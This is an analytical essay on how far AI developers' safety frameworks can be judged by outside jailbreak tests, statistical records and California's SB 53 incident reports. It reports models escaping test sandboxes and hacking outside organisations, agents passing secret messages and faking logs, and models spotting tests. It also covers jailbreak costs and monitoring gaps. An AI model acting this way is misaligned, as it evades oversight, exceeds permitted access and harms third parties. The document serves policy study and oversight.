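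Anthropic tried the ASL-3 filters and kept them. It also tried testing every three months, found the deadline tight and switched to every six months. It learned something about workload from this, but not what a company might miss by testing half as often. Because it never invoked the pause, nobody found out how much a pause would harm the company, whether competitors would slow down too, or how governments would react. Karnofsky predicts that Anthropic would have looked deluded. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. A pause under the old policy could have settled that disagreement, though with some harm to the company. It will probably remain unsettled under the new policy.

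The case of high-level security is less clear. Anthropic tried to plan for the standard and concluded, without attempting it, that it would fail. A serious plan by the people who would have to carry it out is evidence about whether a standard is feasible, and legislators should want to read it. But it is weaker evidence than an attempt, because people who do not want to do something tend to find good reasons why it can't be done.

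Medical researchers also change trials while they are running, sometimes dropping a treatment that is doing badly. But they write down in advance which findings will lead to which changes, so that they cannot adjust the criteria to fit the results. Anthropic did not adopt version 3 in response to a result it had specified beforehand. It weighed many considerations and made a judgment, which is a normal way to run a business but leaves outsiders unable to separate what the company learned from changes in its preferences.

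Frequent revision also makes it harder to compare one period with another. The first version of Anthropic's policy was in force for 392 days, while versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 lasted 37, 27 and 27 days. Many of the recent edits were small, and published comparisons of the versions let researchers see which parts stayed the same. But to study how well a threshold works, researchers need it to stay unchanged until the study ends, and Anthropic has already found that a laboratory trial can outlast the model it was meant to assess.

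The two companies' revisions also went in different directions. OpenAI tightened its controls in 2026 after the July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolating a model was not enough to contain it. Anthropic loosened its commitments about future models after planning showed how burdensome they would be, when no disaster had demonstrated their value. Both companies responded to the evidence they had. If companies usually revise their frameworks this way, the frameworks will drift towards whatever is manageable until something goes wrong, and regulators who copy the latest version will copy the result of that drift.

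## What outside tests of safeguards show

A company learns what a safeguard costs by running it, but not how well it protects. Outside testers can measure the protection by attacking the safeguard before a criminal does. Their results are the closest thing to outcome data on the frameworks.

### Every system failed, some much faster than others

The largest set of results comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. It published its first public summary of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. To test safeguards, its experts pose as attackers and try to make a model answer requests that the developer's policy forbids. They look for a universal jailbreak, which works across many such requests and yields answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

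The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way to break the safeguards of every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail result can't show which company's safeguards are better. The time an expert needs to break them is more informative. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took about 10 minutes to break because it still had a publicly known weakness. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

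Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and progress was uneven. Some very recent models could still be jailbroken with basic methods that anyone can find, while others resisted attacks for many hours. Safeguards were often much weaker outside biology, and some models answered certain forbidden requests without any jailbreak. Models with downloadable weights were especially hard to defend, because users can easily remove the safeguards and the developer cannot fix copies it no longer controls.

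More capable models were not reliably better protected. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, with the success rate of attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the differences depend mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into its defences, and on which models it gives the strongest defences.

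### Tests that name the developer

AISI did not name the developers in its report, which was meant to show trends rather than rank companies. It also didn't say whether one company made both models in the 40-fold comparison. Nobody can therefore use the published data to match those results to developers' frameworks.

AISI had not published a second edition by late November 2026, but several of its later tests of single models do name the developer. The Decoder reported that in spring 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Six hours in cybersecurity is not comparable with seven hours in biology, so this result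 does not show whether the earlier trend continued or reversed.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, provides the most useful comparison between companies. It tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack tried, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each failed for under $300, and $24 was enough in Grok's weakest area.

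### Whether the frameworks deserve the credit

These results fit the claim that the frameworks work as policy experiments, since the two companies with the strongest safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI, also had the highest scores when SaferAI graded the frameworks in 2025. But with only four companies, this match would happen by chance one time in six even if framework scores had nothing to do with safeguards.

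There are also several other possible reasons for the gap:

- Anthropic and OpenAI may simply have spent more on defence. This is difficult to separate from the effect of a framework, because a framework may be the reason a company spends the money. A researcher who compared only companies with equal safety budgets would then remove part of the effect they wanted to measure.
- Newer models can use defences that did not exist when older ones came out. Even if one company made both models in AISI's comparison, better methods could account for much of the improvement over six months.
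- Products differ. A company that publishes its weights can't rely on filters running on its own servers, and a company with many biologists among its customers has more to lose from blocking harmless questions.
- Some companies had help from the testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI attacked prototype safeguards from May 2025, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Anthropic had similar help from AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI.
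- Governments can force a repair. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* recounts that the US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem. FAR.AI published its results four weeks later.

The help that testers give developers is a particular problem for the claim that the frameworks work as experiments. AISI says it aims both to inform governments about risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. The second aim is probably more valuable to the public, but it means that AISI changes the outcome it is measuring, and helps some companies more than others.

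Nearly all the frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, and biological misuse is among the areas that AISI found best defended. This pattern favours the frameworks, because if they direct a company's effort, the areas they cover should be better defended. However, AISI offers another explanation, that a company can more easily block a subject with few harmless uses. Cybersecurity could help separate the two explanations, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover it in their frameworks but many customers have good reasons to ask about it.

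Safeguards can also change a great deal while the framework stays the same. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, repeatedly tested models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts that range from harmless to potentially catastrophic (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). In one week, Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 37 percent of the harmless and borderline questions to answering 57 percent, while it continued to refuse about 99 percent of the hazardous ones. Anthropic's policy had not changed since July. Over about a month, xAI's Grok 4.7 went from refusing 88.5 percent of hazardous requests to refusing about 80 percent. A framework may set a minimum, but someone who tests each company once could easily mistake a recent adjustment for the effect of a policy.

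A fair comparison would run the same test before and after a framework began to require a new safeguard, and would test other developers on the same dates. Suppose an expert initially needs one hour to break the safeguards of either Alder or Birch, the two invented developers. Alder's framework then starts to require better filters. Six months later, breaking Alder's safeguards takes 12 hours and breaking Birch's takes 4, although Birch's framework has not changed. Because Birch improved fourfold without a new requirement, only a threefold share of Alder's twelvefold improvement can be credited to the requirement. Even this estimate assumes that the two companies would otherwise have improved at the same rate and that Birch did not copy Alder's filters.

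AISI may already have some of the data. It was testing models well before Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and has continued since. Publishing the names and dates behind those tests might be enough for a first attempt.

### Testing the safeguard instead of the framework

A safeguard's effect is much easier to measure than a framework's. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied the same underlying model with different layers of protection switched on or off. In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The model refused every request with the full set of safeguards and none with all the biological safeguards removed. SecureBio could therefore see how the same model behaved without protection, a counterfactual that comparisons between companies lack.

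In the same test, an early version of the model refused only 2 percent of the requests when the separate filters, but no other safeguards, were switched off. Earlier OpenAI models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and by 6 November OpenAI had supplied a version that refused every request. The filters had compensated for the model's weakness throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem.

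AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) also tests a single measure, removing dangerous material from a model's training data. AISI found that this reduced the targeted capabilities while preserving others, but that further training might reverse the reduction.

A legislator considering a law that would require such a measure directly may not need to know whether a framework caused a company to adopt it. The legislator needs to know whether the measure works and what it costs, and controlled tests can answer the first question fairly well. The framework's effect matters more for a law that, like several recent ones, requires companies to write a framework but lets them choose the safeguards.

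### Why developers' own results are hard to compare

Developers publish far more test results than outsiders do, mostly in the model reports that accompany a release. If they all reported results in the same way, researchers could compare many more models. McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It has 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, such as whether a report states the number of questions, how testers tried to get the model's best performance, and how well human experts did on the test.

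*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard. Some criteria are alternatives to one another, which left 23 to score. Eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met by any report, and the remaining seven were met by none. No report gave an example question from a test, a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion.

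Even the same test can produce figures that don't match. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave the margin of error but not the human experts' scores, while the other two gave the experts' scores but not the margin of error. OpenAI used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. Its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59 percent, which suggested that the newer model was no better at virology. When SecureBio later used its own harder format, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

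Reed and colleagues studied only three reports from one spring, and they think reporting has improved over time. They also chose companies that were already among the most open, so the average company's reporting was probably worse. But even perfect reports of this kind wouldn't show which framework protects best, because this version of STREAM covers tests of what a model knows and leaves out red-teaming and trials with human participants. Better reporting would help outsiders check whether a model has reached a threshold, but would do little to help them judge the safeguards that should follow.

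*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, proposes a standard way to test whether a model crosses the threshold for helping people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The paper argues that studies of this question are hard to compare because they define novices, baselines and success differently, and it proposes fixing these definitions in advance. Participants would need a little scientific training but no completed degree in the relevant field, and the attacks they plan would have to be capable of causing at least 100 casualties. Experts who don't know which participants used the model would then grade the plans.

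In their trial, one group planned with ordinary internet search, a second planned with the model, and a third planned with search on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. This design let the researchers measure the model's help in writing a plan separately from its help in improving one. The model sometimes gave instructions that experts rated as highly as an expert's own, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. A developer that assessed only the quality of the instructions could have reached a different conclusion.

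The proposal would make studies easier to compare, but it fits some frameworks better than others. Its biology studies would exclude anyone with a biology degree, while Anthropic's threshold concerns people with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Its comparison with internet search is close to OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021. Meta's threshold requires that a model "uniquely" enable an attack, which the proposed studies can't show because the control group has no access to rival models. Companies would have to agree on what to measure before a shared test could give them comparable results.

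### How far resistance to attack stands for safety

Medicine has a long history of misleading proxies. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, reasonably believing that the irregular beats led to sudden death. The drugs suppressed them, but a large trial found that patients who took two of the drugs died more often. A proxy is reliable only if a policy that improves it also improves the real outcome. Researchers could check this for heart drugs by counting deaths, but nobody can do the equivalent for AI catastrophes.

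There is reason to expect some connection, since a person who can't get past a model's safeguards can't get its most dangerous help. But AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because compliance doesn't show whether the answer is correct or whether a novice could use it. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, do the work and avoid getting caught.

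The testers also differ from real attackers. OpenAI gave AISI internal information and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the tests may make its safeguards look weaker than they are in use. But real attackers can take longer and share what they find. Once someone publishes a method that took seven hours to develop, others may need only minutes to use it, until the company fixes the flaw. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work may become a less meaningful measure of a safeguard's strength.

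The same score can mean very different levels of protection, depending on how many attempts an attacker gets. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds, which is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would succeed at least once about 51 percent of the time with the first model and 95 percent with the second. If the developer banned the account after three attempts, the chances would be about 4 and 16 percent. How quickly a developer notices an attacker may therefore matter more than the difference between the models.

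Companies can also improve a score without improving protection much. A model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe, so *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) presents an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. A company may also fix only the failures a tester reports and leave similar ones in place. The jump from 2 to 100 percent in SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra could reflect a general repair or a narrow one, and repeating the same test would not show which. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish pre-release tests from real use, which makes the results of those tests harder to rely on.

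A common scale for the seriousness of failures would help with some of this. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a Frontier Model Forum proposal modelled on the system security specialists use to rate software flaws. A jailbreak that gives a novice major new abilities would then be rated more serious than one that produces a rude poem, even if both took an hour to find.

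However, no rating of a single model can show how the total risk changes. If an attacker can get equally useful help from Grok for $24, raising the cost of breaking Claude from $14,000 to $140,000 protects hardly anyone. It protects more people if Claude is much more capable, because the attacker would then have no good substitute. So a framework could greatly improve its own company's results but barely change the chance of a catastrophe.

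These tests are better evidence that safeguards are inadequate than that they are adequate. If testers can cheaply get accurate, dangerous help from a highly capable model, its safeguards are inadequate, whatever its developer has promised. If the testers fail, this shows only that the safeguards withstood those testers, with that budget, on that date. A regulator could reasonably use such tests to enforce a minimum standard, and FAR.AI has proposed one consisting entirely of defences that some developers already use. But the tests can't show how many catastrophes a framework prevents, because that also depends on how often people try to cause one, which no test of a model can measure.

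## What the absence of catastrophe and the record of incidents show

As far as anyone knows, no AI model has caused a catastrophe on the scale that developers wrote their frameworks to prevent. This doesn't show that the frameworks work, because a catastrophe may simply not have happened yet. Surgeons faced the same problem when keyhole surgery spread in the 1990s and some of them reported long series of operations without a death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded them that a disaster could still happen and recommended a simple formula for how large the risk could still be.

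### How much risk a clean record rules out

A developer-year is one developer operating under a framework for one year. Suppose every developer-year carries the same probability *p* of a catastrophe, and what happens in one has no bearing on the others. The chance of getting through one developer-year safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject a value of *p* if it would have given the clean record less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. The highest value they cannot reject is the solution of

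(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for *n* above 30, because it runs slightly high for smaller numbers.

Twelve developers operating for two years make 24 developer-years. The rule of three puts the upper bound on each developer's risk of catastrophe at 12.5 percent a year, and the exact calculation gives 11.7 percent. Two years without a catastrophe therefore only just rule out a risk that would produce more than one a year on average across the twelve companies.

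The real count is close to 24 developer-years. By early December 2026, Anthropic had operated under a framework for 3.2 years, OpenAI for 3.0 and Google DeepMind for about 2.6. If the other nine companies all started in February 2025, the deadline in the Seoul commitments, they add about 16.5 years. The total is then roughly 25, which gives a bound of 11.3 percent. Some of the nine published their frameworks a few months earlier or later, but this hardly changes the result.

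| Developer-years without a catastrophe | Time this takes twelve developers | Upper bound on each developer's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 years | 12% |
| 300 | 25 years | 1% |
| 3,000 | 250 years | 0.1% |

A regulator choosing between frameworks needs more than an upper bound on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each developer's yearly risk is 0.5 percent under a good framework and 1 percent under a poor one. The chance of 24 developer-years without a catastrophe is then 88.7 percent under the good framework and 78.6 percent under the poor one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.13, so someone who thought the two risks equally probable beforehand should now assign a 53 percent probability to the lower one. The ratio would reach 20 only after nearly 600 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 50 years with twelve companies.

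Comparing companies is even harder. Suppose six of the twelve adopt a new safeguard, and the question is whether it has halved their annual risk from 1 percent. Only those six companies' 12 developer-years are relevant, and the ratio falls to 1.06, meaning that a record without catastrophe is 1.06 times as likely if the safeguard halved the risk as if it had no effect.

### Why the real bound is looser

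These calculations are too generous, because developer-years are neither alike nor independent.

The risk has changed as the models have become more capable. A company running a 2023 chatbot under a strict framework was probably safe from causing a mass-casualty attack, because the chatbot couldn't have helped much with one. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was pausing some internal work on Astra because the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. If the models of the first year could not have caused a catastrophe, that year's twelve developer-years drop out of the calculation and the bound rises from 12 to 22 percent. The higher bound still describes only the past year's models, not next year's, which will be more capable and have no record yet.

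The trials are not independent, because the companies' methods, software and attackers overlap. In the extreme case, a flaw that caused a catastrophe at one company would cause one at all of them. The twelve developers would then count as one, so two years would give two trials, and the bound would be 78 percent.

The truth is presumably well short of that, but the summer of 2026 gave some reason to worry about shared flaws. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. The disclosures may have been closer together than the breakouts themselves, since one company's disclosure gives others a reason to search their own records and makes it less embarrassing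 to report what they find.

### Starting from what people already know

A bound of 12 percent is a strange summary of anyone's beliefs about the risk. Few people thought before 2023 that every developer had an even chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and few now think that 11 percent is as plausible as 1 percent. The rule of three doesn't account for such judgments. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that these judgments matter too much to leave out when an event has never happened.

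Their example is a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors have given a new one to 167 patients, and none has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the old agent's rate. Neither that limit nor the observed rate of zero helps a doctor much in choosing between the two agents.

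Winkler and colleagues start instead with a prior, a probability distribution for what someone believes about the risk before seeing the data. A reasonable person might expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15 percent, and be 95 percent sure the risk is below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, that person should expect a risk of 0.022 percent and be 95 percent sure it is below 0.11 percent.

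Statisticians often try to avoid such judgments by using a "noninformative" prior, which is supposed to favour no particular answer. These priors usually give similar results, but they disagree when nothing has happened yet. For 24 clean developer-years, a prior that makes every yearly risk from 0 to 100 percent equally likely gives an expected risk of 3.8 percent, another standard choice gives 2 percent, and a third gives zero. Before any data, these priors also put a 50 percent chance on the risk being above one half, which hardly anyone believes about a contrast agent or an AI developer.

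Using the upper bound as an estimate can mislead, even though it may seem cautious. The daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first newborn to test positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negative results. When the rule of three's upper bound was used as the test's false-positive rate, the probability that she had the disorder was only 1.8 percent. With a prior based on medical experts' advice, it was 5.3 percent. A legislator who used 12 percent as the baseline risk when estimating how many catastrophes a law would prevent would make a similar mistake, because almost any law would look worthwhile.

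An informative prior is the better method, but it cannot settle the argument about frameworks. Suppose an optimist expects a yearly risk of 0.1 percent per developer and a pessimist expects 10 percent, each as firmly as if the estimate rested on 20 developer-years of experience. After 24 developer-years without a catastrophe, the optimist should expect 0.045 percent and the pessimist 4.5 percent. Both estimates have fallen by more than half, but the pessimist's is still 100 times the optimist's. Radiologists could base a prior on the known record of the old agent, but no older kind of frontier AI has a comparable record. A prior about AI has to come from tests of models, views about attackers and analogies with other technologies, and people disagree about these.

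### A catastrophe would not stay with one developer

Unlike a reaction to a contrast agent, which harms the patient who received it, a catastrophe caused by one company's model could kill people who use another company's model or none at all. Whether an AI catastrophe happened this year therefore has the same answer for all twelve developers, whatever their frameworks contain, so researchers can't use it to compare the frameworks' effects.

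Whether a catastrophe happens also depends mostly on the developers with the weakest safeguards. Suppose eleven developers each have a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and a twelfth has a risk of 5 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then about 6 percent. Halving the risk at all eleven would lower that chance to 5.5 percent, while halving it at the twelfth alone would lower it to 3.6 percent. A catastrophe could still happen even if eleven of the twelve frameworks had worked.

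Researchers could try to get around this by assigning each catastrophe to the developer whose model was involved, which would give them separate outcomes to compare. But several parties may have contributed to each outcome. In July, the result depended on Hugging Face's defences as well as OpenAI's. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. If Hugging Face had been less watchful, OpenAI could have had a worse record under the same framework.

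Developers' safeguards also cover only their own models. OpenAI warned in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many models from other developers, including ones anyone can download, will soon have comparable abilities. A leading developer could then follow an excellent framework perfectly while the yearly risk to the public went up.

### Predictions that nobody wrote down

The record would be more useful if companies had predicted how often their safeguards would fail. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticises them for not doing so. It reviews frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and finds no provision in any of them for "putting probabilities on anything". The essay appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence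 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, though the series presents its authors' own views.

Collman and colleagues want the framework to set up a process for estimating the chance that the company fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance that it fails to notice when a model has acquired one, the chance that it cannot protect against it, and the risk that remains after every protection. They don't insist that the framework itself include the numbers. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. They accept that a company's early numbers would be guesses and that critics would attack them, but they see that criticism as much of the reason to publish. They also suspect that an honest estimate of the total risk would look unacceptable, which would give companies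 a reason not to calculate it.

The record cannot contradict probabilities that were never stated, just as it cannot contradict missing targets for safeguards. A stated probability of catastrophe would not have helped much so far, though. If every company had correctly predicted a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, 25 developer-years without a catastrophe would have been 98 percent likely. If the true risk were ten times as high, that outcome would still have been 78 percent likely. Predictions about the steps that could lead to a catastrophe are much easier to test. If a developer had put the yearly chance of a model escaping from an isolated test environment at 1 in 1,000, and one escaped within months, outsiders would have good reason to distrust that estimate and any others made by the same method.

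Karnofsky had already answered this kind of criticism in December 2024. He conceded that the commitments were vague and lacked many features of risk management in older industries. But he thought the likely alternative to preliminary commitments was "essentially holding off on risk management" until the risks were much clearer. He advised critics to pay less attention to rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

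This is a good answer to anyone who wants a nuclear-style risk assessment before a company may publish a framework. It is less convincing against Collman and colleagues, who would accept a guess as long as the company updates it. A rough probability, marked as preliminary and revised every few months, would fit Karnofsky's own method of releasing something early and improving it. Outsiders could also learn more from the revisions, because they could see whether the company had become more or less worried and whether its earlier estimates had been any good.

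### What smaller failures can add

Industries that seldom have disasters learn a great deal from near misses. Collman and colleagues describe how petroleum companies investigate incidents and near misses, partly so that they can document risks they had not expected and either plan how to deal with them or have a manager sign to accept them.

Near misses also happen often enough to count. Suppose models at twelve developers escape from test environments ten times a year in total, and one escape in 200 leads to a catastrophe. Catastrophes would then happen about once every 20 years. If a new safeguard halves the number of escapes, the drop should be distinguishable from chance within about three years, much sooner than it would be from counting catastrophes.

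The figure of 1 in 200 is the weak point, because nobody knows the true figure and a safeguard can change it. A filter that stops all the clumsy escapes but none of the skilful ones would greatly reduce the number of escapes while leaving most of the danger.

### What developers must report to California

California has the first US law that requires developers to report such events. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

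- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

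The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

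In California, a developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Failing to report can cost a company up to $1 million per violation, as Kumayama, Levi and colleagues note in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*.

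The public sees little of this. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text of the act on Counsel Stack, a legal website. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information for the legislature and the governor. As of May 2026, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Cal OES page about the reporting portal, explained how to file a report but did not list the number received. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, at a hearing on 10 August.

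The anonymised summaries will be of limited use for comparing frameworks, because readers will not know which framework each incident happened under. State officials will know, so they could make comparisons that outside researchers can't, and they may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. But officials will have few cases to compare, because three of the four definitions require actual harm, and in a near miss the worst harm did not occur.

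*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It recommends that California make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Tracing two incidents to their causes

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first large test of the reporting rule. Nobody died or was injured, and the break-in led to no mandatory report. An official from the emergency office told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

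KQED said that the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the act's wording is slightly narrower. It excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Mission Local reports that the agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, so one could argue that the incident belonged in the fourth category. When officials and critics can interpret a definition differently, the number of recorded incidents depends partly on whose interpretation is used.

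OpenAI's own account describes some of the causes. The company had not extended the safeguards on its released models to all its internal evaluations, and its systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved. OpenAI concluded that its current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. An internal team had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related problem in July did not know how significant those signs were.

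This points to a gap in OpenAI's framework, which tied its misuse safeguards mainly to a model's release. The models involved were being tested, and one of them was never meant for release. The incident is good evidence against the assumption that an unreleased model needs fewer protections. One such case is also enough to refute a claim that an environment is secure, however many other tests went well.

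The incident does not show that another company's framework would have worked better. *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Three companies with quite different frameworks had similar failures, which suggests that the differences between the frameworks mattered less here than something they had in common. Collman and colleagues had already criticised Anthropic's policy for having standards for deployment and security but none for training or development. Legislators can use these accidental experiments to decide where to look for a shared gap, but not to judge which framework is best.

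Judging OpenAI's framework by this incident would require knowing whether the company followed it and whether following it could have prevented the incident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the models' behaviour, but OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, which are the questions that would connect the incident to the framework.

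A smaller incident the same summer is even harder to attribute. According to OpenAI, Irregular, a company that tests its models, ran a hacking exercise in a simulated environment that Irregular had accidentally connected to the internet. The fictional target's name matched a real web address, and a model that had been told it had no internet access attacked the real website, apparently treating it as part of the simulation. The immediate cause was a contractor's mistake, and any capable model might have done the same.

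The framework did not require OpenAI to check its contractors' test environments. If that omission counts against the framework, then any accident would count against a framework that did not specifically cover it. Even a framework detailed enough to rule out this mistake would probably have left out other mistakes.

### Counts need denominators

KQED asked how often models had gone out of control at companies that chose not to mention it, and nobody in government could answer in July. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers had disclosed none, which could mean that they had better safeguards, ran fewer risky tests, didn't notice failures or kept quiet about them.

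A count of incidents means little without a denominator, the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. Suppose Alder, the invented developer with the strict framework, has six escapes in a year and Birch, its careless rival, has two. If Alder ran 3 million tests and Birch ran 200,000, Alder had 2 escapes per million tests and Birch had 10. Developer-years are a poor denominator because they would count the two companies' exposure as equal. Tests, or hours that agents spend with access to tools, would be better.

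SB 53 requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California could use these reports to count the incidents developers reported, but not to work out how often incidents occur.

The numerator also depends on what counts as one incident. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the message board that they used to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also got into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and an application on another cloud platform. Someone could count this as one incident, one per organisation affected, or one per agent that broke the rules. If two companies use different conventions, their totals are not comparable, even if both report honestly.

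Better detection also raises the number of reported incidents. Suppose Alder has 20 incidents in a year and notices 10 percent of them, so it reports 2. The next year it improves both its safeguards and its monitoring. Incidents fall by half to 10, but Alder now notices 60 percent of them and reports 6, so its record looks three times as bad.

Something like this is happening at OpenAI. After July, it improved its monitoring and searched earlier training runs for similar behaviour. It now requires monitoring of all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol learn or work with tools. In September, it disclosed six more cases, all from training or testing, and introduced a process for tracking and publishing such cases. In one, an unreleased model wrote itself notes to disregard its normal constraints. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without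 asking the user. An analyst quoted by Chan called the process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction. If OpenAI had seven or eight known incidents and a less open company had none, that would be a very poor reason to prefer the less open company's framework.

Voluntary disclosure can also leave out incidents. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. A legal duty to report would help, but SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident. Companies that monitor more closely will therefore have more incidents they must report, which gives them a disincentive to monitor. Keeping the reports confidential reduces that disincentive by sparing companies bad publicity, but it also keeps the evidence from researchers.

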